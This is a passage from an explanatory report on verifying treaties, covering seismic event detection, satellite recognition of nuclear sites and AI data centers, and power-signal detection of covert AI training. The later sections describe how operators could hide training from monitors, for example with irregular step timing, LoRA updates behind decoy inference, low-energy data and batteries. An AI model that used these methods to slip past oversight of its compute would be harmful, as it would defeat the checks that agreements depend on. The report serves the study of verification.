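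| Share of the program's events absent from the bulletin | 55.90% | 52.54% |

NET-VISA thus cut missed events by 55%, close to the original claim. It hardly reduced the share of unconfirmed events, which stayed above half. Some of those events were real but too weakly recorded to meet the bulletin's criteria, so the share of false events is lower. The list still has so many errors that it is useful only because analysts check it.

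The bulletin is also an imperfect standard, since analysts built it by correcting Global Association's draft and then adding events from NET-VISA and other searches. A more independent test used events from 2013 that seismologists had located to within 5 kilometers. NET-VISA found 93 of these that neither the older program nor the analysts had listed. In another trial, analysts re-examined three days of data to check 116 extra candidate events from NET-VISA. They accepted 42 as real, but only 6 met the criteria for the bulletin.

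*Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, which also used Chinese and international earthquake bulletins, found that NET-VISA was generally better than Global Association but missed some events that the older program detected, which supports running both.

The data center has used NET-VISA operationally as an additional event scanner since January 15, 2018, nine years after the project began (Qorbani, Ali and colleagues, 2022). *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) presented tests of a version configured for the full processing chain. In 2025, the center was adding the program's events to its automatic lists, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025). The developers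 were also working on priors based on five to ten years of data. They could leave these priors unchanged for a year or more to make the results more consistent.

Test-ban monitoring can produce such figures because natural seismic events provide many test cases. Analysts saved 42,782 events in 2013, nearly all of them natural. Nuclear tests are far rarer, and North Korea has carried out the only six since 2006. Global Association detected all six, but North Korea did not try to conceal them. The miss rates above are therefore good estimates for ordinary seismic events, but an explosion that a state muffled in a large cavity could be much less likely to be detected.

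### Early work at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, is at an earlier stage. In July 2024 it announced a research challenge to find uses for AI in its work (OPCW, 2024), and it later selected four projects on chemical identification and forensics. The projects were still unfinished in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). The secretariat was also examining whether AI could review states' draft laws for implementing the convention, but this legal work has little bearing on whether anyone is making chemical weapons.

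In April 2026 a working group on AI recommended using AI in verification. Its recommendations include digitizing and translating all declarations, with experts checking the extracted data, and searching the declarations for anomalies (OPCW, 2026). A declaration could conflict with earlier ones for an innocent reason, such as a clerical error or a new production line, so an alert would mainly prompt staff to ask the state about it.

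The working group also wants to apply AI to spectral data, the patterns that instruments record when they analyze a chemical sample. Software could compare an unknown pattern with those of known substances and suggest a match. This would come closer to producing a finding than anything the IAEA's camera software does, because identifying a nerve agent can provide the central evidence for an accusation. The recommendations include working with the OPCW's designated laboratories, which analyze samples for the organization. These laboratories could test a model on degraded samples, mixtures, and substances absent from its training data. The last test matters most for newly developed agents, because a model that can choose only among known chemicals would misidentify them.

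## Image-recognition tests on nuclear sites and data centers

An inspectorate's cameras and seismic stations cannot search a country for undeclared buildings. Satellites can photograph the whole country, and image-recognition models can sort the photographs. In published tests, these models often find about nine in ten of their targets, but mostly at known sites or for objects with a distinctive shape. Analysts can estimate the power of a known AI data center fairly well, but they still find new ones largely through news reports and company announcements.

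### How a model reads overhead images

A satellite image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), for example, a tile of 299 by 299 pixels covers a square about 300 meters on each side. People label a set of tiles to train the model. A classifier then scores each new tile on how likely it is to contain the target, while an object detector draws a box around each suspected object. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for instance as building, road or water.

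The operator of a detection system has to choose the score that counts as an alarm, and a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. *Object Detection in Satellite Imagery using 2-Step Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used two networks to find golf courses. The first picked out candidates and was tuned to miss as few golf courses as possible, and the second removed the false alarms.

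Training on look-alikes also helps. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), an excavator detector repeatedly mistook ground graders for excavators, which look similar from above. After its developers added graders as a separate class, precision rose from 81% to 91%. A treaty verifier could likewise add separate classes for ordinary factories and warehouses.

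Change detection compares images of one place from different dates. The simplest method compares them pixel by pixel, but shadows and seasons also change pixels. *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* (Larson and Laffite, 2022) describes an IAEA system that first labels buildings, roads and water. It can then screen for changes in the labels, and analysts can check those changes against the state's declaration. *Change Detection Using Deep Learning Based Semantic Segmentation for Nuclear Activity Detection* (Song, Lee and colleagues) uses a similar comparison to look for signs of preparation for a nuclear test, such as moved equipment.

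An analyst with a single example can search by similarity instead. The model turns each tile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software ranks all tiles by how close their embeddings are to the example's. A common measure for two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This method is the image counterpart of the text search in FatCat, the toolkit described in the previous section. It is suited to finding rare facilities because it needs few examples, but it always returns a closest match, even when the country has no second site.

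### What the satellites can see

| Sensor | Pixel size | Revisit time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical | About 0.3 m at best | Up to several times a day | Cloud, darkness and narrow images |
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | About 5 days | Cloud, darkness and no small equipment |
| Commercial radar | About 0.25 m at best | Hours to days, depending on the number of satellites | Sharpest images cover only a few kilometers |
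| Free thermal (Landsat) | 100 m | About 8 days | One pixel can cover a whole building |

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight and produce the images that people find easiest to read. Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they don't need sunlight. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) argues that optical images are now sharp enough for most verification and that the larger gains come from taking them more often. More frequent images also increase the need for automatic sorting, because analysts can't look at every site several times a day.

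Thermal sensors record heat. The next section covers what heat can reveal about activity inside a building.

### Tests on nuclear and military sites

Reactors are a natural starting point because their locations are public. Elliott, Shields and Trevino (2022), in *A Review on the State of the Art of Machine Learning*, listed 330 known reactor sites and began collecting images of them at resolutions of 0.41 to 1.8 meters per pixel. The team at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States could not get separate, usable images for 19 of the sites. Its first classifier reached an average accuracy of 86%. The paper gives no precision or recall, does not describe the test set, and does not report testing the classifier on a region left out of the training data.

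Accuracy, the share of all images that a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of how well it would perform in a search. Nearly every tile of a country contains no reactor, so a program that always answered "no reactor" would be more than 99.9% accurate. If the Idaho classifier wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary tiles, a search of one million tiles would produce about 140,000 false alarms. The Idaho result was an early one, from before the team had tuned the model or added the artificial images it planned to use.

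The team also planned to search for enrichment and fuel fabrication plants whenever the model found an unlisted reactor, but had no results for this step. Enrichment plants are much harder to identify than reactors because the world has few of them and a centrifuge hall can look like any other large industrial building. Other sensors may not help much. Glaser and Niemeyer report that centrifuge enrichment was the hardest to detect of the nuclear activities the IAEA considered in a study of air and other environmental samples.

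Cooling equipment can help to identify a reactor, though coal and gas plants need it too. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) tested a model on four types of cooling at thermal power plants. Accuracy averaged 87.5%, ranging from 99% for plants that draw water from a river or the sea to 70% for mechanical draft towers, which use fans and can resemble ordinary buildings. The data included only 22 examples of these towers. There were 2,112 images of thermal plants, so the same plants probably appear many times, which makes the test easier if the model was trained on some of those images.

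For mines, the nearest comparison is with other sites that leave a patch of cleared ground. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) tested detectors on fracking wells in both sharp and coarse images. On the sharp images, its better-documented model had a recall of 94% and a precision of 90%. On Sentinel-2 images, recall fell only to 88%. The F₁ score, which combines precision P and recall R, was 0.90:

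F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

This implies a precision of about 92%, so using the free images meant missing more wells but apparently didn't add false alarms. A uranium mine may be just as visible as a fracking well, but an analyst would still have to determine what the mine produces.

The best evidence on searching a large area comes from an earlier study of air-defense missile sites by Marcum and colleagues, summarized in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*. The study covered about 89,000 square kilometers of China, which a neural network narrowed to some 2,100 candidate locations covering about 135 square kilometers. Novice analysts reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. A traditional visual search would have taken 81 times as long, about 57 hours, with nearly the same F₁ score of around 0.90.

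In that trial, the network only sorted candidates, and people decided which were missile sites. The 2020 paper adds separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and combines their results. A truck alone is weak evidence of a missile site, but several trucks beside a launch pad are much stronger evidence. The same method could help identify a nuclear plant with a recognizable set of buildings, though it would help less with a single plain hall.

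No comparable public test appears to exist for missile silos. The people who recognized China's silo fields by their inflatable domes did something like a search by example, since another researcher had already found silos under such domes at a missile training area, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. A detector trained on the domes might have found the same fields faster, but it would probably have missed silos under a different kind of cover.

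*Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation* (2025) comes closer to testing how well a model transfers. Han, Ha and colleagues trained a model partly on images of well-known nuclear complexes, then tested it on nuclear facilities in images from various sources. It outlined most of the structures of interest, with some false positives. Such a model would save analysts time at a known complex, but outlining a building is much easier than recognizing that it belongs to a nuclear program.

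### The visible parts of a data center

Analysts recognize an AI data center mainly by the equipment outside it. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that maps large data centers, lists three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, often with rows of fans, stand on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a regular row of rectangular boxes along its sides. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a gray slab covered with electrical equipment.

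The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Most of the equipment is recognizable in images with 50-centimeter pixels. Counting the small fans on a chiller, a machine that cools the water or air for the computers, requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

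Construction is easier to follow than operation. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and walls before installing the cooling and electrical equipment. Even free images with 10-meter pixels show the clearing and the large buildings. The developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an inspector could have asked about the discrepancy.

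Counting equipment can also reveal a breach of a specific limit. Colossus, a data center in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A treaty limit on visible equipment would be just as easy to check, but governments are more likely to want limits on the chips inside.

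### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers can draw. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer ends up as heat, so the cooling capacity limits the computing. Analysts first identify the type of cooling unit and measure its size or count its fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the capacity of each unit. The rest is arithmetic:

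computer power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total site power = computer power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

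Most estimates will be less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or double the model's figure, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these same reference values, so errors at new sites could be larger. After further analysis, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of the model's figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

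Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. People noticed that the figure was implausibly high for a building of that size. An automated system would need a similar check before anyone used its estimates in an accusation.

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides the electrical power supplied to the computers by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other equipment. For example, if each chip draws 1,000 watts and the combined overhead multiplies that by 1.74, a 100 MW site would hold about 57,000 chips. The type of chip usually has to be identified from company statements or sales data because satellite images can't show it. The owner of the chips may also rent them to someone else.

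Epoch AI checks its estimates against permits, company statements and known chip numbers where it can. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and analysts settled on 147 MW. Few treaty verifiers would have this much information. Air-quality permits, which list generators and their capacity, are often online in the United States, but a government hiding a data center would be unlikely to publish one.

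### Finding a site that nobody has announced

All these estimates start with a known location. Epoch AI usually learns the location from company announcements, news, social media or existing databases. After a newspaper reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, analysts searched satellite images of one county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found unfamiliar data centers by chance while looking for others nearby.

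By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that its map included 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In its methodology, it now estimates the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The estimate shows how much computing power can be missing from a careful public map even when most owners have no particular reason to hide it. It is not a detection probability, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and has not searched every country systematically.

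Automated tools for tracking construction are more advanced than those for finding data centers. Vantor (2026), a satellite-image company, advertises object-detection models that help customers monitor data-center projects. No one appears to have published error rates for an automated data-center detector, so nobody outside the companies can say how many sites such a tool would miss or how many warehouses it would wrongly flag.

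*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (2024) describes a more general construction detector, which shows how a search might work. The detector first scans a large area at 10-meter resolution and discards candidates smaller than 7,200 square meters, about the size of a soccer field, or larger than 8 square kilometers. It then examines the remaining sites in sharper images and rejects any where it detects neither site preparation nor active construction. It should pick up many new data centers, but also shopping malls and factories, so another method would have to tell them apart.

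Other sensors have the same difficulty. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis that draws nearly 1 GW. The satellite scans the area every hour, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers. At an unknown site, the same pollution could come from any gas plant or factory in the pixel.

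### New regions, reused buildings and underground halls

Parada and colleagues attribute the shortage of labeled nuclear images to the small number of known cases, the images' sensitivity, and the expert work that labeling takes. A developer who tests only on declared plants risks mistaking a country's usual building style for signs of nuclear work.

Larson and Laffite found that models made for urban areas were harder to apply to nuclear sites, where buildings vary more in size and type. Buildings with the same purpose also differ between regions. Data centers in China and the United Arab Emirates often have their substations indoors, so a detector that relied on seeing outdoor substations, as in the United States, would lose one of its three main clues. A fair test would leave whole countries out of the training data and report the share of sites the detector misses in each.

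Some data centers have little visible equipment outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet one building can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. A state with a covert program could still use it by accepting the extra cost or using older chips.

Tools such as GeoWATCH rely on detecting construction, and reusing an existing building avoids most of it. Colossus occupies a former appliance factory, but its new turbines, chillers and substations were easy to see. A smaller cluster in a factory that already had enough power and cooling might need few visible changes. Underground halls are even harder to monitor, since a satellite can photograph only the excavation, entrances and vents. The section on camouflage and forged data covers deliberate concealment.

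### Whether to search for data centers or track chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that states should focus on tracking AI chips rather than hope to detect secret data centers. Their main worry is distributed training, in which several data centers train one model together. A state could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a government could easily afford it.

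Each of these sites would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide both the power supply and the extra cooling. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so at that rate the same amount of computing would need about 1.5 MW three years later.

Many sites of this size are legitimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and even more exceed 6 MW. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and large hospitals also use power continuously. Because so few of these sites would be real violations, most alarms would be false.

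Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center power went to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data center would waste effort. It could also expose classified government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so monitoring production requires access to far fewer places.

Large data centers may be detectable by their cooling equipment and the heat they give off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating are hard to hide. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add that infrared sensors could reveal the heat of a site hidden from view. They also list ways to avoid detection, such as building underground or pumping the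 heat into a large body of water.

Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the site. Epoch AI's argument is convincing for a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts, but much less so for a 6 MW cluster. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power. But splitting a large project creates more sites to find. If a search had a 5% chance of detecting each cluster, independently of the others, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20. The chance would be much lower if all 20 used the same effective disguise. A single cluster of 5,000 chips might also look like an ordinary business, so inspectors would still need evidence that it was part of a banned training run.

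Chip tracking also has gaps. It works best for chips that inspectors can follow from the factory, but companies have already installed huge numbers of chips, and smugglers may have moved others. Scher and Thiergart therefore favor monitoring both chips and data-center construction, with more reliance on the chips. Each method could also guide the other. If an inventory showed 100,000 chips missing, analysts would know roughly how much power and cooling to look for, but not whether it was at one site or spread across 20.

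## Measurements of electricity, heat and grid signals from data centers

Once analysts have found a data center, they still have to work out what its chips are doing. Every calculation uses electricity, so a power reading gives a rough estimate of how much computing a site did. Readings taken in quick succession can also show whether the chips were training a model or serving users. In laboratory tests, software has told the two apart with about 97% to 98% accuracy, but mostly on single chips and with equipment that an inspector could use only inside the building.

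### From megawatts to operations

The estimate multiplies the number of chips by what each one does:

operations = (site power / power per chip) × peak speed × use rate × time.

As an illustration, a site that draws 100 MW holds about 71,000 chips if each chip accounts for 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling. If each chip runs for 90 days at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the site performs about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. For comparison, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a US executive order that temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

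Only the 100 MW comes from a meter. The chip type and use rate are assumptions, and changing them greatly changes the answer. The rows on chip age below assume that computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, the rate given in the previous section.

| Change to the example | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Use rate of 20% | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Use rate of 60% | 3.3 × 10^26 |
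| Chips two years older | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Chips two years newer | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| Older chips and 20% use | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| Newer chips and 60% use | 8.5 × 10^26 |

The same 100 MW could correspond to less than half of the American threshold or to more than eight times the threshold. An inspector who could identify the chips would remove most of this uncertainty, but the estimate could still vary by a factor of three depending on the use rate.

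Even the peak speed of a known chip depends on the number format its owner uses. An A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, can do 19.5 trillion operations a second on standard 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers.

### How much computing a power reading can miss

Kimpson and colleagues asked how much extra work an owner could hide from a perfect power meter. They model a chip's power P as

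P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power the chip uses regardless of how much it computes. The meter shows only P, and the owner controls much of the rest. On an A100, r ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to be costly. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, but the data also mattered. Changing only the values being multiplied nearly doubled the energy.

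An owner could exploit this by running the declared work on data that needs little energy, letting the verifier assume that it needed a lot, and spending the difference on hidden work. The energy limit is

hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy) / r_hidden.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit operations, which use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, while the hidden work runs 8-bit operations, which use 0.51. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Because 8-bit operations run twice as fast, the hidden work could then reach 1.16 times the number of operations the chip could do in the whole period with 16-bit numbers.

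The limit of 1.16 is pessimistic, since no real program may reach all the extremes at once. The team built a cheating program that used the same energy as an honest one and hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The largest amount an owner could hide therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The verifier can narrow this by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy. That would lower the limit to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the clock speed of the owner's chips during the work. No deployable method can establish the clock speed yet, and without it the limit stays near 1. The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier also assumes that the hidden work resembles parts of a real language model and that the chip is never cold and idle. The first assumption is reasonable because multiplying zeros is useless to a cheater, but the team tested only two configurations that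 resembled parts of a real model. The team also measured energy with the A100's own counter, whereas an outside meter would include cooling and power conversion losses, which would loosen the limit.

Power measurements are more useful for checking a full account of a site's computing. Baker and colleagues propose such a check as one of their six layers of verification. A verifier would confirm the declared jobs by partly rerunning them, add up the computing they needed, and compare the total with an estimate from power meters. A large gap would point to undeclared work. Their list of unsolved problems includes predicting how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw.

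### Why training makes power swing

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step at once. They first compute how the model should change, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange their results, and power use falls by about 30% until the next step begins. The cycle repeats about once a second. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so their power use rises and falls together.

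This synchronization makes the pattern visible from a distance. When the power draw of 10,000 chips fluctuates in step, the total fluctuates 10,000 times as much as one chip's. If the chips fluctuated independently, their ups and downs would largely cancel, and the total would fluctuate only about 100 times as much.

When a data center serves users, its power draw may fluctuate as strongly as in training, but without a steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times. The chips process each prompt in a short, intense burst and then generate the answer piece by piece, while the software keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones.

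Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm that works from a single meter for the whole facility. The rhythm of a real run drifts, for example when a chip overheats, so the detector has to follow it:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
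3. It compares each frequency with the median for that frame.
4. It searches for the strongest path through all the frames, with a penalty for every jump in frequency.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted widely. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% under moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second.

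Even a 1% false-alarm rate per recording would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no violations. The team therefore combined each day's recordings into one test, which flagged only 3 of 2,000 days without violations.

These results all come from simulation. The training patterns follow published measurements, but the team simulated serving with its own model, which it has not checked against real recordings. The detection rates for undisguised training are therefore plausible, but the false-alarm rates could be quite different at a real data center.

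The team also tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each training step so that the steps came at irregular intervals. The strongest version of this method escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs. In a small training experiment, the method needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. A government might accept that increase, though it would be a heavy burden for a company.

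### Classifying the work on real chips

Researchers testing real hardware have mostly measured one chip at a time. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, sampled ten million times a second, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference (running a finished model). When tested on language models it had not been trained on, it correctly classified 97% of the traces as non-AI work, training or inference.

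The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights, a step limited by memory rather than arithmetic. The disguise that was hardest to detect kept this step short by updating only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, and surrounded the updates with decoy inference. A classifier trained on the other disguises detected it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote that rule for this disguise, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect new ones. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

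*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. At the 71,000-chip site in the example above, that rate would flag about 2,200 chips at any moment even if the owner was doing nothing wrong.

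Classifiers worked better on new hardware when their training data was more varied. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of chip out and trained on the other eight, accuracy on the omitted type was above 99%, but a classifier trained on a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-center chips. Classifiers had more trouble with new disguises than with new chips. When the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier, the updated version caught only 43% to 87% of disguises of a kind it had not seen.

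Software supplies these readings, and an owner who controls the software could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware. A separate current probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

### Comparing a site with samples of permitted work

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying chip activity from signals such as power was "likely difficult" if a state tries to deceive. They suggested that such a state might disguise training as inference by making it 20% slower, a slowdown it could easily tolerate. The disguises in later experiments slowed training by more than that, but a well-funded state could look for ones that slow it less.

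As a remedy, Scher and Thiergart also proposed that the owner give inspectors temporary access to its code, so that they could confirm that the chips were doing permitted work while they recorded the power. Afterwards, the inspectors would need only the power readings, which they would check for closeness to the recorded samples. This test is harder to cheat because the power readings from hidden training would have to resemble those from that specific work, not just differ from those of ordinary training.

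Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200 GPU running a small language model. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted activity, which consisted of idling and the two stages of answering users. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways. On a test day, it also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was serving users for only about half an hour of that time, so the true false-alarm rate during service could be as high as six an hour.

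The method depends on honest recordings, some to define permitted work for the detector and others to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left recordings of the idle chip out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which inspectors would notice at once. But when he added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings, the detector raised no extra alarms and missed every window of training that used the hardest disguise to detect. It still caught undisguised training, so inspectors would have to test it with disguised training as well to find the problem.

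The samples also have to cover several days and every kind of permitted work. A detector based on four minutes of recordings from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A company that serves many models would need far more recordings than Kimpson used, and he did not test how the method scales.

Classifiers brought in from elsewhere did worse. Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings from the same type of chip. One detected the disguised training runs that ran alongside service to users, but it also labeled all permitted prompt-reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake, but it missed one of the disguised runs completely. Differences in the recording setup may explain some of these errors, though a real inspectorate would face such differences at every site.

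Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For instance, each group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but slow links to the outside. The slow links would have enough bandwidth to send text answers but too little for a large training run. This approach requires inspections and cameras at the site, but no access to code.

### Signals from outside the building

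A verifier without access to the site has to rely on weaker signals. The following figures are rough physical estimates for the same 100 MW site rather than tested detection limits.

Utility records are the most direct evidence of a data center's electricity use. A site drawing an average of 100 MW would use 216 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days, and its billing meter would easily register a change of 1 MW. However, billing meters usually record totals for 15 minutes or an hour, so they don't show the one-second power swings that training causes. The verifier also needs the cooperation of the utility, which the accused state may own.

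Grid frequency can be measured at any wall outlet on the data center's grid. When demand rises, the generators slow down slightly, which lowers the frequency. Suppose that training makes the data center's power swing by 30 MW, from 15 MW below its average to 15 MW above, and that the rotating machines on a large grid store 1.5 million megajoules. Each half-second of high demand then takes an extra 7.5 megajoules from the machines and lowers the frequency by about 0.0001 hertz. The frequency normally varies by about a hundred times as much. A long recording might still reveal a steady rhythm, but not its source, because frequency is almost the same across the grid.

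Harmonic sensors detect distortion in the shape of the alternating current, which server power supplies can cause. The sensor has to be on the same local power network as the servers. Car chargers and factory motors also cause distortion, and filters can remove it, so the signal is at best a hint that there are a lot of electronics nearby.

Satellites can take thermal images of a data center without permission, but they measure surface temperature, and most of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapor. If 1% of a 6 MW site's heat radiated from the area covered by one 100-meter Landsat pixel, that area would be about one degree warmer. Sun and wind can change a roof's temperature by much more. Scher and Thiergart mention thermal imaging only as a possible way to confirm that a data center is switched off. Landsat views a site about every eight days, so it could not measure how much computing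 took place between images.

Water and gas use can be more informative. Removing 1 MW of heat by evaporation takes about 35 cubic meters of water a day, so a 100 MW site would need about 3,500. If the site generated its own electricity from gas at 40% efficiency, it would burn roughly 570,000 cubic meters of gas a day.

| Signal | Access needed | Smallest load it might resolve | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
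| Utility records | Utility or grid operator | About 1 MW | Power generated on site |
| Grid frequency | Any outlet on the same grid | Over 100 MW on a large grid | Location |
| Harmonics | Sensor on the local network | A site that dominates the local network | Amount and type of work |
| Thermal satellite images | None | Several MW in good conditions, often more | Activity between images |
| Cooling water | Water utility or flow meter | About 1 MW | Sites cooled by air |
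| Gas | Pipeline operator or flow meter | About 1 MW | Power taken from the grid |

### Generators, shared buildings and batteries

Many legitimate features of a data center can distort these measurements. If the 100 MW site got 30 MW from its own gas turbines, a verifier using only the electricity bill would estimate 50,000 chips instead of 71,000. The verifier could correct this by combining electricity and gas records, if it could get both.

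Estimates of AI power use can be too high when AI chips share a building with other servers. If ordinary cloud servers use half the power, an estimate that assigns all of it to AI chips will be twice as high as it should be. Separate meters for each tenant would help, but inspectors would then have to check which cables lead to which machines.

Some harmless equipment and work also make power use rise and fall in a rhythm similar to that of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that an A100's power management can cause a swing about once every two to three seconds. Running a finished model over a large set of documents can also produce regular cycles. A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms for each site and ignore them, but an owner who learned the list could adjust its training to match one of those rhythms.

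Batteries are the most serious problem because companies have good engineering reasons to install them. Large, regular swings in demand strain the grid, and operators already work to smooth them. A battery that discharges during each burst of computing and recharges during each pause could hide this pattern from an outside meter without slowing the training. The verifier could move the meter between the battery and the computers, or measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the meter has to go there too, and inspectors would need the access that outside measurements were supposed to avoid.

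## Statistical checks of state declarations against trade and customs records

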